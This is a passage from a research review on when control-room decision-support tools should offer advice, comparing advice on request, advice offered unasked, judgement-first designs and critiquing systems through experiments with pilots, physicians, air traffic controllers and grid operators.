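At 14:00, P × L is 10, which is less than the loss from interrupting the operator, so pull is better no matter how rarely the operator asks. Push suits problems that are both likely and serious, and pull suits the rest. The choice is hard in practice because nobody knows r, since request logs record only the questions that operators asked.

Requested advice looks most promising where operators can tell from a visible event when to ask for it. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers knew to ask for a ranking of patients when more were waiting than there were ambulances. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms were silent, so its operators had no reason to open the display that showed the failed lines.

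It is less certain that operators ask least when they are busiest. Some participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Busy operators will presumably ask if asking is quicker than the alternative, but typing a question to a chat assistant is often no quicker.

### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) directly compared requested advice with advice offered unasked. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, replanned flights whose routes ran into storms. Airline dispatchers do the same kind of planning from the ground, so the task is closer to control-room work than the use of pilots might suggest.

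The software showed the aircraft's route on a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
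- **Automatic:** The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer's suggestion was already on the screen when the case began. It was the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

| Pilots out of ten who ... | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
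| Case 2: chose the faster northern side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: chose the shorter northern side of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's advice was good or at least reasonable in every case but the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. There the computer treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Texas thunderstorms are volatile and these two could have merged, so a route to the west was better.

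Four pilots in ten accepted a poor plan that the computer had offered unasked. This result is well known, but it is weaker than it sounds. One pilot in the sketching group found his own way to the same route, so the suggestion cannot account for all four. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the split of one, three and four, which could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least as large as that between one and four if the designs made no difference.

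Pilots who had to request a route from the computer made similar choices in all four cases to pilots who received one automatically. The statistically significant differences in the routes chosen, in the first two cases, came from the sketching group, which had no route from the computer. Having a computer's route changed pilots' decisions, but having to ask for it made little difference.

Think-aloud records from the first case show how this happened. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw how close the next leg ran to the forecast storm. This made them wonder whether the forecast might be wrong, and six of the ten flew farther north to be safe. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and accepted it without examining it closely. Both routes were acceptable in this case, but the habit of not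 questioning the forecast was dangerous in the third case.

Having to ask for advice did not protect pilots from this, partly because they could ask before thinking much about the problem themselves. One pilot in the request group began the first case by seeing whether the computer could find a route, then checked the fuel and arrival time and accepted the route. Giving advice only on request doesn't ensure that operators have formed their own view first, and requiring them to do so is a separate design choice.

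The wording of the request mattered too. In the third case, pilots who asked for no turbulence and no precipitation got the poor eastern route, while those who allowed a little of each got the better western one. Even the request that sounds safest can produce a poor route, because the computer applied it to a forecast that might be wrong. Operators who word their own requests need to know what the tool leaves out, such as the chance of forecast error.

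In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Several drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without examining its weather as closely, which is a form of automation bias even though they had considered an alternative. One of them later told the researchers that he would have preferred the western route.

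It is unclear why the request group explored least. Perhaps people feel they have already checked a route when it meets limits they set themselves. Ten pilots are too few to support that explanation, but it would be worth testing with users of chat assistants, who also write their own requests.

Planning without advice also led to some inefficient routes. In the second case, four of the sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind display. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

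The experiment also leaves out the main weakness of requested advice, which is that operators who haven't noticed a problem won't ask for help. Every pilot knew there was a problem because the researchers told him to decide what the aircraft should do. The main drawback of unrequested advice, interruption, is missing too, because the pilots had no other work. The study tests only how advice affects operators who are already looking at the problem, and its results give no sign that asking for advice makes them more critical of it.

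### The same test with airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers are a better match for control-room staff because they plan and monitor flights from an operations centre. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 of them. Smith (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

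"Brittleness" here means that software fails in situations its designers did not anticipate or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but Smith argues that the software may already have shaped that person's view. This also applies to requested advice if the operator asks early. A designer who wants an independent check on the machine therefore has to consider when the advice arrives in the operator's reasoning, which a request button alone doesn't control.

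Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm and show them together, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose. They warn that people may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. They also propose that the software warn about, or hold back, any route too close to a developing storm. That would have caught the poor suggestion in the third case, but only because the designers would have known what to look for.

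### Asking for a way out of an aircraft conflict

NASA tested requested advice in an air traffic control simulation in August 2007 (Homola, 2008). Four recently retired controllers and five students with aviation knowledge resolved predicted conflicts at current traffic levels and at two and three times those levels. In manual mode, they tried out new routes themselves. In interactive mode, they could ask the software for a resolution and then use, change or reject it. In fully automated mode, the software resolved the conflicts without them.

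In the thesis *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, Homola reports significant safety benefits from the automation. This finding supports giving controllers such software, but it provides little evidence about whether they should have to ask for its advice, because the experiment had no mode in which the software offered a resolution unasked and left the decision to the controller. Moving from interactive to fully automated mode changed both who started the exchange and who made the decision.

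The simulation is more useful as an example of how to divide the work. Software detected the conflicts in every mode, so controllers never had to suspect a problem before asking for help. They knew which two aircraft were involved and that the tool could propose a resolution. They only had to find time to ask and then judge the answer. Finding time was easier than it would be on a real shift, because the simulation covered only part of a controller's job.

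### GridOptions

GridOptions, the tool for Dutch grid operators, is the clearest example of decision support in a live control room that offers more than one option. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses it to prevent congestion, which occurs when power flows exceed what the lines can safely carry. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations.

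The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for a range of good but different solutions instead of a single best one. The operator can then compare options on several criteria. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, the tool shows evidence for and against each option, whereas an ordinary recommendation only invites the operator to accept or reject it. This is meant to draw on operators' expertise and reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

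Layton and colleagues recommended a similar approach for flight planning. It could help an operator notice a weakness that a single recommendation would hide, but only if the evidence includes that weakness. If every option relies on the same wrong forecast, a list of ten may look more reassuring than a single suggestion but is no safer.

Communication with the tool is also mainly one-way. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) point out in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that GridOptions gives operators information and recommendations that they cannot work with the tool to refine. Operators therefore lack one of the main benefits of requested advice, the ability to ask a better question after a poor suggestion.

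### Three designs for three time frames

To design a version that operators could question, Koster and colleagues held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud as they made decisions. Their reasoning depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the forecasts disagree, but only minutes in real time, when the problem is clear. The researchers drew up a different sequence of steps for each time frame.

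| | Real time | Same day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation** | Equipment has failed and the grid is outside its safety limits | The tool expects congestion, with moderate uncertainty | Four forecasts show congestion but differ on where and how severe |
| **What appears unasked** | A notification of the problem and its urgency | The expected congestion; later, an alert if the chosen plan becomes less effective | The congestion in each forecast |
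| **What the operator requests** | One quick calculation for a chosen region, with a five-minute limit | A calculation with one substation's layout fixed, then another with two fixed | Solutions for two of the forecasts, a test of each set against the other forecast, then a refined calculation |
| **What the operator decides** | One plan to carry out now | A series of actions to take as conditions change | Whether to wait and keep monitoring the plan |

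In every time frame, the system points out the problem and the operator requests the new calculations. NASA's interactive mode and the warning symbol planned for German train dispatchers divide the work the same way. This prevents the worst failure of advice given only on request, in which nobody asks because nobody has noticed the problem, and still lets operators decide what to ask. The number of requests rises with the time available, from one in real time to three when planning a day ahead.

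In the same-day design, operators choose a plan, then tell the system to keep recalculating as forecasts change and to alert them when conditions go beyond the plan's limits. The system still pushes the alert, but the operator has requested it and understands what triggers it. Such an alert should be easier to interpret than one whose trigger a software company chose years earlier. But operators can only request alerts for failures they anticipate.

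The real-time sequence is the least plausible because an operator must read a notification, review existing plans, choose a region, set limits, wait for a calculation and compare the results while the grid is outside its safety limits. If the five-minute limit refers to the computer's running time, the calculation alone could take more than half of the eight minutes that Czech dispatchers had in July 2025. Existing plans would be available immediately, so a safer design might let the operator carry one out while the new calculation runs.

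Advice given on request can also create clutter. A few rounds of questions about three periods of congestion would leave the operator with a dozen or more sets of results, some out of date. Koster and colleagues therefore include a panel that tracks each calculation and the one it builds on. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) writes that TenneT operators already have to search large amounts of information across separate systems when forecasts don't match real conditions. A tool that operators have to query in another window would add to that search.

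Koster and colleagues propose designs without measuring their effects. Their sessions with operators are a reasonable basis for deciding what to build, but they cannot show whether operators would make the requests, phrase them well or choose better plans as a result.

### What people ask language-model assistants

Logs from AI assistants in use at least show what people ask when they have the choice. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in a security operations centre put to a language model over ten months. Such analysts monitor computer networks for attacks. Like control-room operators, they work from screens and handle a stream of alerts, many of them false.

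Analysts mostly asked the model to explain things, such as what an unfamiliar computer command would do, or to improve the wording of technical messages. Exchanges typically lasted one to three turns. Analysts seldom left high-stakes decisions to the model, such as whether an alert was a real attack. Some went from trying it occasionally to using it routinely.

These analysts had already found something to ask about, usually because another system had raised an alert or they had come across a strange command. The logs are consistent with the idea that requested advice works well for understanding a problem someone has already noticed, but they don't cover attacks that nobody thought to investigate. Explaining a command is also an easy task for a language model, because the analyst can supply the text to be explained. Answering a grid operator who asks why a line is overloaded requires live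 measurements and a simulation.

eGridGPT is an attempt to provide both. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe it as a concept for a grid operator's assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The operator begins with a question, and a language model interprets it alongside live data and drafts possible actions. The system tests them in a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid, and passes on only the most promising. Operators can then add complications, such as a failure of communications equipment. After another round of simulation, the system removes options that could cause serious disruption, and the operator makes the final choice.

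Requiring each suggestion to work in the simulation would answer a common objection to language models, that they produce plausible but false statements. But it would not catch errors that the simulation shares. If a plant sends no live data, as happened in the Czech incident, the digital twin may be just as wrong as the operator.

The results so far concern a much easier task. Choi and colleagues had a language model match equipment names in the model used for live operations with those in a separate planning model, which took about a minute instead of weeks by hand. This saves engineers tedious work, but it does not show that eGridGPT gives good advice during a disturbance, and Choi and colleagues do not report using it in a live control room.

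*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a later set of slides by Kroposki, one of the project's leaders, shows a related tool for alarms. In an invented example, an operator who suspects a certain kind of fault asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool proposes a series of actions for the operator to approve or refuse, such as restarting a communications link, recalculating the power flows and changing the output of power stations. It also warns of a possible energy emergency and brings up the relevant procedure.

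The operator asked one question and got several decisions to make, so the exchange began with requested advice and moved closer to advice offered unasked. Yes-or-no answers are quick, which matters in an emergency, but they keep the operator from framing the problem. They also make it easy to approve the third proposal because the first two were sensible. The slides do not report use in a live control room either.

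Nuclear plants have gone further with a simpler kind of assistant. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports the August 2026 launch of NIVA, which answers plain-language questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports. It can also find records of similar events at other plants. Companies including Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, piloted it for six months, and it is now available to US plants that belong to the industry bodies involved.

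Atomic Canyon, the company behind NIVA, describes the launch as a move into everyday operational use, but the article describes staff looking up documents and does not mention operators using NIVA to run a reactor. A troubleshooting assistant, which would be closer to that work, was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

Document lookup works well on request because people usually know when they need a rule or a precedent. Grid operators have this need too, and Choi and colleagues note that the North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages. An assistant that found the right paragraph in seconds could save operators time even if they never asked it what to do, provided it showed them the original text to check.

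### Experiments with proactive assistants

Recent experiments with language-model assistants that offer help unasked have mainly involved programming. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu et al., 2025), 18 people programmed with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to prompts, the second also offered help unasked, and the third did the same while showing where it was working and keeping its messages next to the relevant code. People worked more efficiently with unasked help than with the prompt-only version, but the help also disrupted their work. The third version was less disruptive than the second.

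*Need Help?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a randomised experiment in which adding unasked suggestions to a programming assistant brought significant benefits, though these depended on details of the design. Both results are evidence against the assumption that people do best when an assistant waits to be asked. Programmers may not ask because they don't realise the assistant could help, or because writing the question takes too long, and operators face the same obstacles.

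The programming tasks otherwise have little in common with control-room work. An overloaded line keeps getting hotter while the operator thinks, but code doesn't change while the programmer does. A programmer can also run a suggestion, see it fail and undo it within a minute, whereas an operator who disconnects the wrong line may black out a town. Because programmers in an experiment have only one task and no field crew on the telephone, an unwanted suggestion does little more than disrupt their concentration.

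The gain in efficiency is therefore hard to generalize to a control room, but the disruption would probably occur there too, since it appeared even among people who could safely stop and read. Pu and colleagues' remedy of placing help beside the work it concerns also fits the problems that German train dispatchers had with a separate window. Programming experiments cannot show how often a busy operator would fail to ask about a problem that is not yet visible. To measure that, researchers would have to hide developing faults in a realistic simulation and count the ones that nobody asked about.

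## Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

A request button doesn't make operators think first, as the pilots who asked for a route straight away showed. If a designer wants an independent view from the operator, the system has to collect that view before it reveals its own recommendation. In the overload scenario, the two orders would work like this:

| | Advice first | Judgement first |
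|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The forecast and the suggested reconnection appear together | The forecast appears alone |
| Step 2 | The operator tests the reconnection in the simulator | The operator studies the grid, tests remedies and enters a choice, such as redispatch |
| Step 3 | The operator carries it out, changes it or looks for something else | The system reveals the suggested reconnection |
| Step 4 | | The operator compares the two and decides |
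| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The six minutes are an invented but plausible figure, with four for the operator's own search and two for the comparison.

Giving advice first saves the operator a search, but it also narrows the question from how best to relieve an overloaded line to whether the suggested reconnection would work. An operator who finds that it would work may never discover that redispatch would have left the grid safer. Having the operator judge first keeps the search broad, but it takes more time and gives the operator a choice to defend, which may lead them to dismiss better advice.

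### What an independent view adds

Suppose there are only two remedies and one of them is right. The operator alone picks the right one 80% of the time and the machine 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on the right remedy in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time. They disagree in the other 26% of cases, which include 80% of the machine's mistakes.

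If the machine is right 90% of the time, an operator who sees its advice first and always adopts it will also be right 90% of the time. The operator's agreement then gives no extra assurance that the advice is correct, and there are no disagreements to show where it may be wrong. Forming a judgement first helps only if the operator investigates disagreements, because always switching to the machine's answer would give the same 90%.

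The calculation also depends on the mistakes being unrelated, which they won't be if the operator and the machine share the same faulty data.

### Physicians who diagnosed first

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam, Tan and Teo compared the two orders. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases with AI advice alongside the clinical information, with advice after a first diagnosis, or with no advice. Accuracy and calibration (how well people's confidence matches their accuracy) were best when the advice came after a first diagnosis and worst without advice.

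Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning than those who saw the advice from the start. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, which is evidence against the worry that people who have committed to a judgement will ignore later advice.

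A randomised trial published in 2026 suggests the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors work through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other 43 answered first.

| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
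| Mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Doctors without the AI scored 75%, so both orders helped. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment, with a 95% interval from 1% to 16%. Everett and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for further study.

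The two experiments may have produced different results because the quality of the advice differed. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored close to 90% alone, well above the unaided doctors, so an order that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Some invented figures for the share of operators who reach the right decision show how this works.

| | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
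|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 95% | 40% |
| Judgement first | 88% | 65% |

If the advice is correct with probability a, the share of correct decisions is 0.95a + 0.40(1 − a) with advice first and 0.88a + 0.65(1 − a) with judgement first. Advice first produces more correct decisions only when a is above about 78%. If a mistake made on wrong advice does three times as much harm as one made despite correct advice, advice first does less harm only when a is above about 91%.

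A control room would need to know how accurate the tool is in the situation at hand, and its average accuracy can mislead. A tool that is right 95% of the time on ordinary days may be right much less often in a disturbance unlike anything in its training data, when a mistake would also do the most harm.

The trial's design may also have reduced the difference between seeing the AI's analysis before and after making one's own. In both groups, the AI then produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, so even doctors who saw the AI's analysis first got a comparison with their own.

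Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3% of cases where the AI went first. This is probably because the language model had been given the doctor's answer. Control-room software should therefore finalize its recommendation before it receives the operator's choice, so that none of their agreement comes from the software copying the operator.

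Experience may affect how people respond to a second opinion. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation). It argues that delayed advice makes contradictions more obvious. This can threaten senior experts, whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. Senior dispatchers might react similarly, particularly if colleagues can see the screen.

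None of these doctors faced a situation that got worse while they thought. In Everett and colleagues' trial, which used written cases, judging the case before seeing the advice took doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions. Only the second difference was statistically significant, but in the overload scenario a delay of either length would rule out redispatch.

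### Making people wait, ask or look at the background

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. Among the 199 participants, some saw the advice only on request, some had to wait for it, and some had to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The task was making choices about food, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't show how long a control-room operator could safely wait for advice.

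Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether people judge advice better when they know the background. In each of two experiments, 90 online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They needed no relevant experience and had no time limit. Some first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, others saw it and answered questions about it, and the rest saw none. Everyone then studied charts of the proposed landing, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

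In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time. Volunteers without the background information often accepted its wrong recommendations. Among volunteers who had seen the information, final agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40%, a statistically significant effect. This group also reported more effort and mental demand.

Srivastava and colleagues always gave the recommendation after the volunteer's own decision, so they did not test the order of advice and judgement, although they describe their technique as structuring the order of information. They varied whether volunteers saw the background at all. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, and volunteers without the background could not see those conditions. Before looking at the landing charts, volunteers with the background also got an extra piece of advice from the AI, an assessment of whether conditions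 were risky, which was always correct.

The result is still useful for control rooms. Asking operators for a first judgement does little good if they lack the data to form one. A dispatcher who must choose a remedy without knowing which power stations are running can only guess, and may then feel committed to that guess.

### Checking a diagnosis that arrives with the fault

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded how people check advice that comes before their own judgement. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An alarm signalled each fault, and in three of the four groups an aid displayed a diagnosis at the same time. For some students, the aid also listed the actions to take or offered to carry them out. The fourth group had no aid.

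The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the software recorded what each student had looked at before ordering a repair. The students trained for most of a day. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

The students did check, opening about 93% of the readings they needed on average. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed the diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

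Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading.

Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students followed a wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of these could not report them correctly, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.

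A log of which screens an operator opened can overstate how much they checked, because they can open a screen without taking in what it shows. Forcing operators to open the evidence before they can accept a recommendation has the same weakness. A better test would be to ask them to enter the value of the one reading that would prove the recommendation wrong, because they would have to look at that value to enter it.

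No group in the experiment diagnosed the fault first and then saw the aid's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that this order would have solved the problem. The success of the students without an aid suggests that it might have.

The aid also helped overall. On the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, students who had it were right nearly every time, while those without it were right 91% of the time and made about 1.6 wrong first repairs each. The aid's single failure led to an average of 0.4 wrong repairs per user. But the mistakes an aid causes happen on the same fault for everyone who uses it, so a second operator with the same screen may not catch them.

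Seeing the aid fail also helped. In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly throughout the session. Including wrong advice in training is a promising alternative to holding advice back, and it takes no time during a real event. However, the longest sessions lasted only a few hours, so it is unclear whether the effect would survive months of correct advice.

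### Systems that criticise the operator's choice

A critiquing system, or critic, goes further than a second opinion by critiquing the user's own solution. According to Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, written for Canada's defence research agency, a critic takes both the problem and the user's solution as inputs, whereas an ordinary advisory system takes only the problem and produces a complete answer. Irandoust distinguishes a differential critic, which works out its own solution and compares the user's with it, from an analytical critic, which looks for faults in the user's solution directly.

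An analytical critic can be useful even if it lacks the knowledge to solve the problem itself. For example, a critic for a power grid might be unable to plan a full response to an overload but still detect that a proposed switching step would overload another line.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested the idea with medical technologists, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood so that a transfusion will not cause a dangerous reaction. The software, called a critic, monitored their work and pointed out errors as they went along. Technologists who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than those without any support. They still tended to do better on a case that went beyond the software's knowledge base. In the route-planning experiments, by contrast, poor advice led people towards a poor plan.

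Guerlain and colleagues explain that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. But that difference on the hardest case was only a trend, and the main comparison was between a critic and no support, so it cannot show whether a critic is better than a recommendation.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of the software in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One version completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologists' work as they did the analysis themselves. The version that completed parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors. The versions differed in who did the work as well as when the computer responded, so timing may account for only part of the difference.

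In 2006, a busbar switching by E.ON's dispatchers in Germany raised the current it was meant to reduce. If they had entered the step in a critic before carrying it out, a quick simulation with accurate data could have shown the increase. The critic could have been useful without suggesting a better remedy, but it would have had to run after the dispatchers chose the step and before they moved the switches.

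A critic adds little delay when the operator's choice is sound, because it can stay silent. But like a tool that gives advice only on request, it can't help with a problem that nobody has noticed. Operators who expect the critic to catch mistakes may also stop checking their own work and rely on its silence instead. Irandoust reports the view that people tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a person because the computer's criticism stays private, but a control room with shared screens and recorded actions offers less privacy.

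### Disagreement over the solution itself

Operators may also reject advice simply because they would solve the problem differently. In studies of air traffic control, "strategic conformance" means a match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the controller's own. These studies are the only ones in this section that tested control-room operators.

In the original experiment, 16 controllers received advice on resolving aircraft conflicts. Some of it was their own earlier solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster, but still rejected it 25% of the time. They believed the advice came from a machine, so the rejections might look like prejudice against machines.

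Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied five experienced controllers and nine trainees to look for the reason. One possibility was that people solve the same conflict differently at different times. Every participant dealt with one conflict four times, in disguised form. By one measure, seven always turned the first aircraft behind the other, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. A controller who would now choose differently has a reason to reject their own earlier solution, regardless of who or what suggests it.

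There was less evidence for the other explanations. The trainees accepted about 72% of the advice with either of two displays. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, whether the screen attributed them to a colleague or to automation, although they rated the supposed colleague slightly better. With so few people and almost no rejections, the experiment could not have detected a moderate bias against machines.

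Some participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. A 95% acceptance rate can therefore include advice that controllers thought was wrong, which matters because a controller who disagrees may have seen something the software missed.

Matching advice to the person also had less effect this time. Trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions modelled on their own solutions and 12 of 18 modelled on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seem to have been willing to accept a solution that worked, even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

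MAHALO, a later European project, tested the idea with 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that suggested turns based on their own habits, the group's habits or a calculated optimum. They could accept, adjust or override each suggestion. The analysis covered 32 controllers.

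Controllers did not always agree more with personal advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian scenario they agreed more with the optimised advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it much less. The optimised advice differed between the two countries.

| Optimised advice | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance it aimed for between the aircraft | 6.6 and 7.7 nautical miles | 10.7 and 10.5 nautical miles |
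| When it appeared | About 20 seconds into the scenario | 96 to 114 seconds into the scenario |

The Swedish advice came later, giving controllers more time to form a view, and it kept aircraft about twice as far apart as the usual minimum. A comparison between the countries therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of wider spacing.

Timing cannot explain differences between controllers in the same country, because they all received the same optimised advice at the same moment in each scenario. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers in each country by how close their usual separation distance was to the advice's target distance. Those whose habits were closer generally responded better. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the suggested distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other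 half altered it by 2.6 nautical miles.

This is reasonable but not very strong evidence that the solution matters. If Westin and colleagues compared the halves on all seven measures in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would reach statistical significance by chance. Eleven were significant, one of them in the opposite direction.

Explanations did not increase acceptance overall, but they made the target distance clear, which helped controllers see when it differed from their own preference. This is useful if the aim is an informed decision. A designer who sees many rejections should therefore find out what operators would have done without the advice before changing its timing.

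The advice in these trials was seldom simply right or wrong. Passing at 7 miles or at 10 is safe, and the choice trades efficiency against the controller's margin for surprises. Rejecting such advice does little harm, and tailoring it to the controller could avoid needless disagreements. But tailoring would be a poor remedy where one answer is clearly better, because the software would repeat the operator's mistakes and lose its value as a second opinion.

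Researchers could separate the effects of timing and disagreement by recording each controller's first choice, then randomly varying when the advice appears and what it recommends. If timing matters, controllers should respond differently to the same suggestion depending on when they see it. An effect of disagreement should lead them to reject a solution that differs from their own, whenever they see it.

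### When there is no time to wait

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend, in guidelines drawn from MAHALO, that a system give its advice before the operator has decided how to act. Yin and colleagues' results favour the opposite. MAHALO did not compare advice given before and after a decision, so the guideline reflects the judgement of experienced designers rather than a direct test. Cocchioni and colleagues also observe that controllers under time pressure generally want any workable solution and may not want to make the effort to understand it.

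Operators can form their own judgement before seeing the advice only if the lead time is long enough. In the overload scenario, this takes eight and a half minutes, with two and a half for noticing, reading and coordinating, and six for forming and comparing views. Redispatch leaves only five minutes, so the suggestion has to appear with the forecast for redispatch to remain possible. Reconnection leaves fifteen minutes, which gives the operator time to think first.

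Even then, the system should not wait indefinitely for the operator to enter a choice. An operator who is already studying the problem needs another three and a half minutes to test and coordinate a suggested reconnection, so the system would have to show the suggestion by 14:11:30. The Czech dispatchers in 2025 searched for a switching remedy for most of their eight minutes and found none that worked. If a system had waited for them to choose a remedy before showing its own, it would not have shown it before the grid collapsed. Operators therefore also need a way to indicate that they have no answer yet and want to see the system's suggestion.

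A controller with less than ten seconds to separate two aircraft on parallel approaches cannot form an independent view and then compare it with advice. Controllers would have to do that thinking beforehand, by agreeing which warnings call for an immediate instruction and by practising with a system that is sometimes wrong.

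## Support triggered by workload, past decisions or the clock

The operators who most need help may be too busy to ask for it or to open a notice. Adaptive systems try to solve this by monitoring the operator as well as the equipment. They switch support on when a measurement suggests that the operator is struggling or soon will be, and switch it off again later. The decision to push an ordinary alert depends on whether the danger justifies the interruption, while an adaptive trigger also depends on an estimate of how much the operator can handle.

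### What the triggers measure

| Trigger | Typical measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Brain activity, heart rate, eye movements | Many things besides workload change the readings |
| Task load | Number of aircraft, alarms or waiting tasks | The same load may be easy for one operator and hard for another |
| Behaviour | Response times, screens opened, alarms acknowledged | The same behaviour can have several causes |
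| Past decisions | New problems that the operator's actions create | A temporary problem may be part of a plan |
| The clock | Time since the last prompt | The interval has no connection with the operator's needs |

Physiological triggers often use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026) estimates air traffic controllers' workload by dividing the strength of one band of brain waves at the front of the head by that of another band further back. Blinks, movement and other interference spoiled about a fifth of the recording on average, and the researchers filled the gaps with synthetic values. Synthetic values may be acceptable when the data is analysed after the recording, but a live trigger needs a rule for when it has no usable reading.

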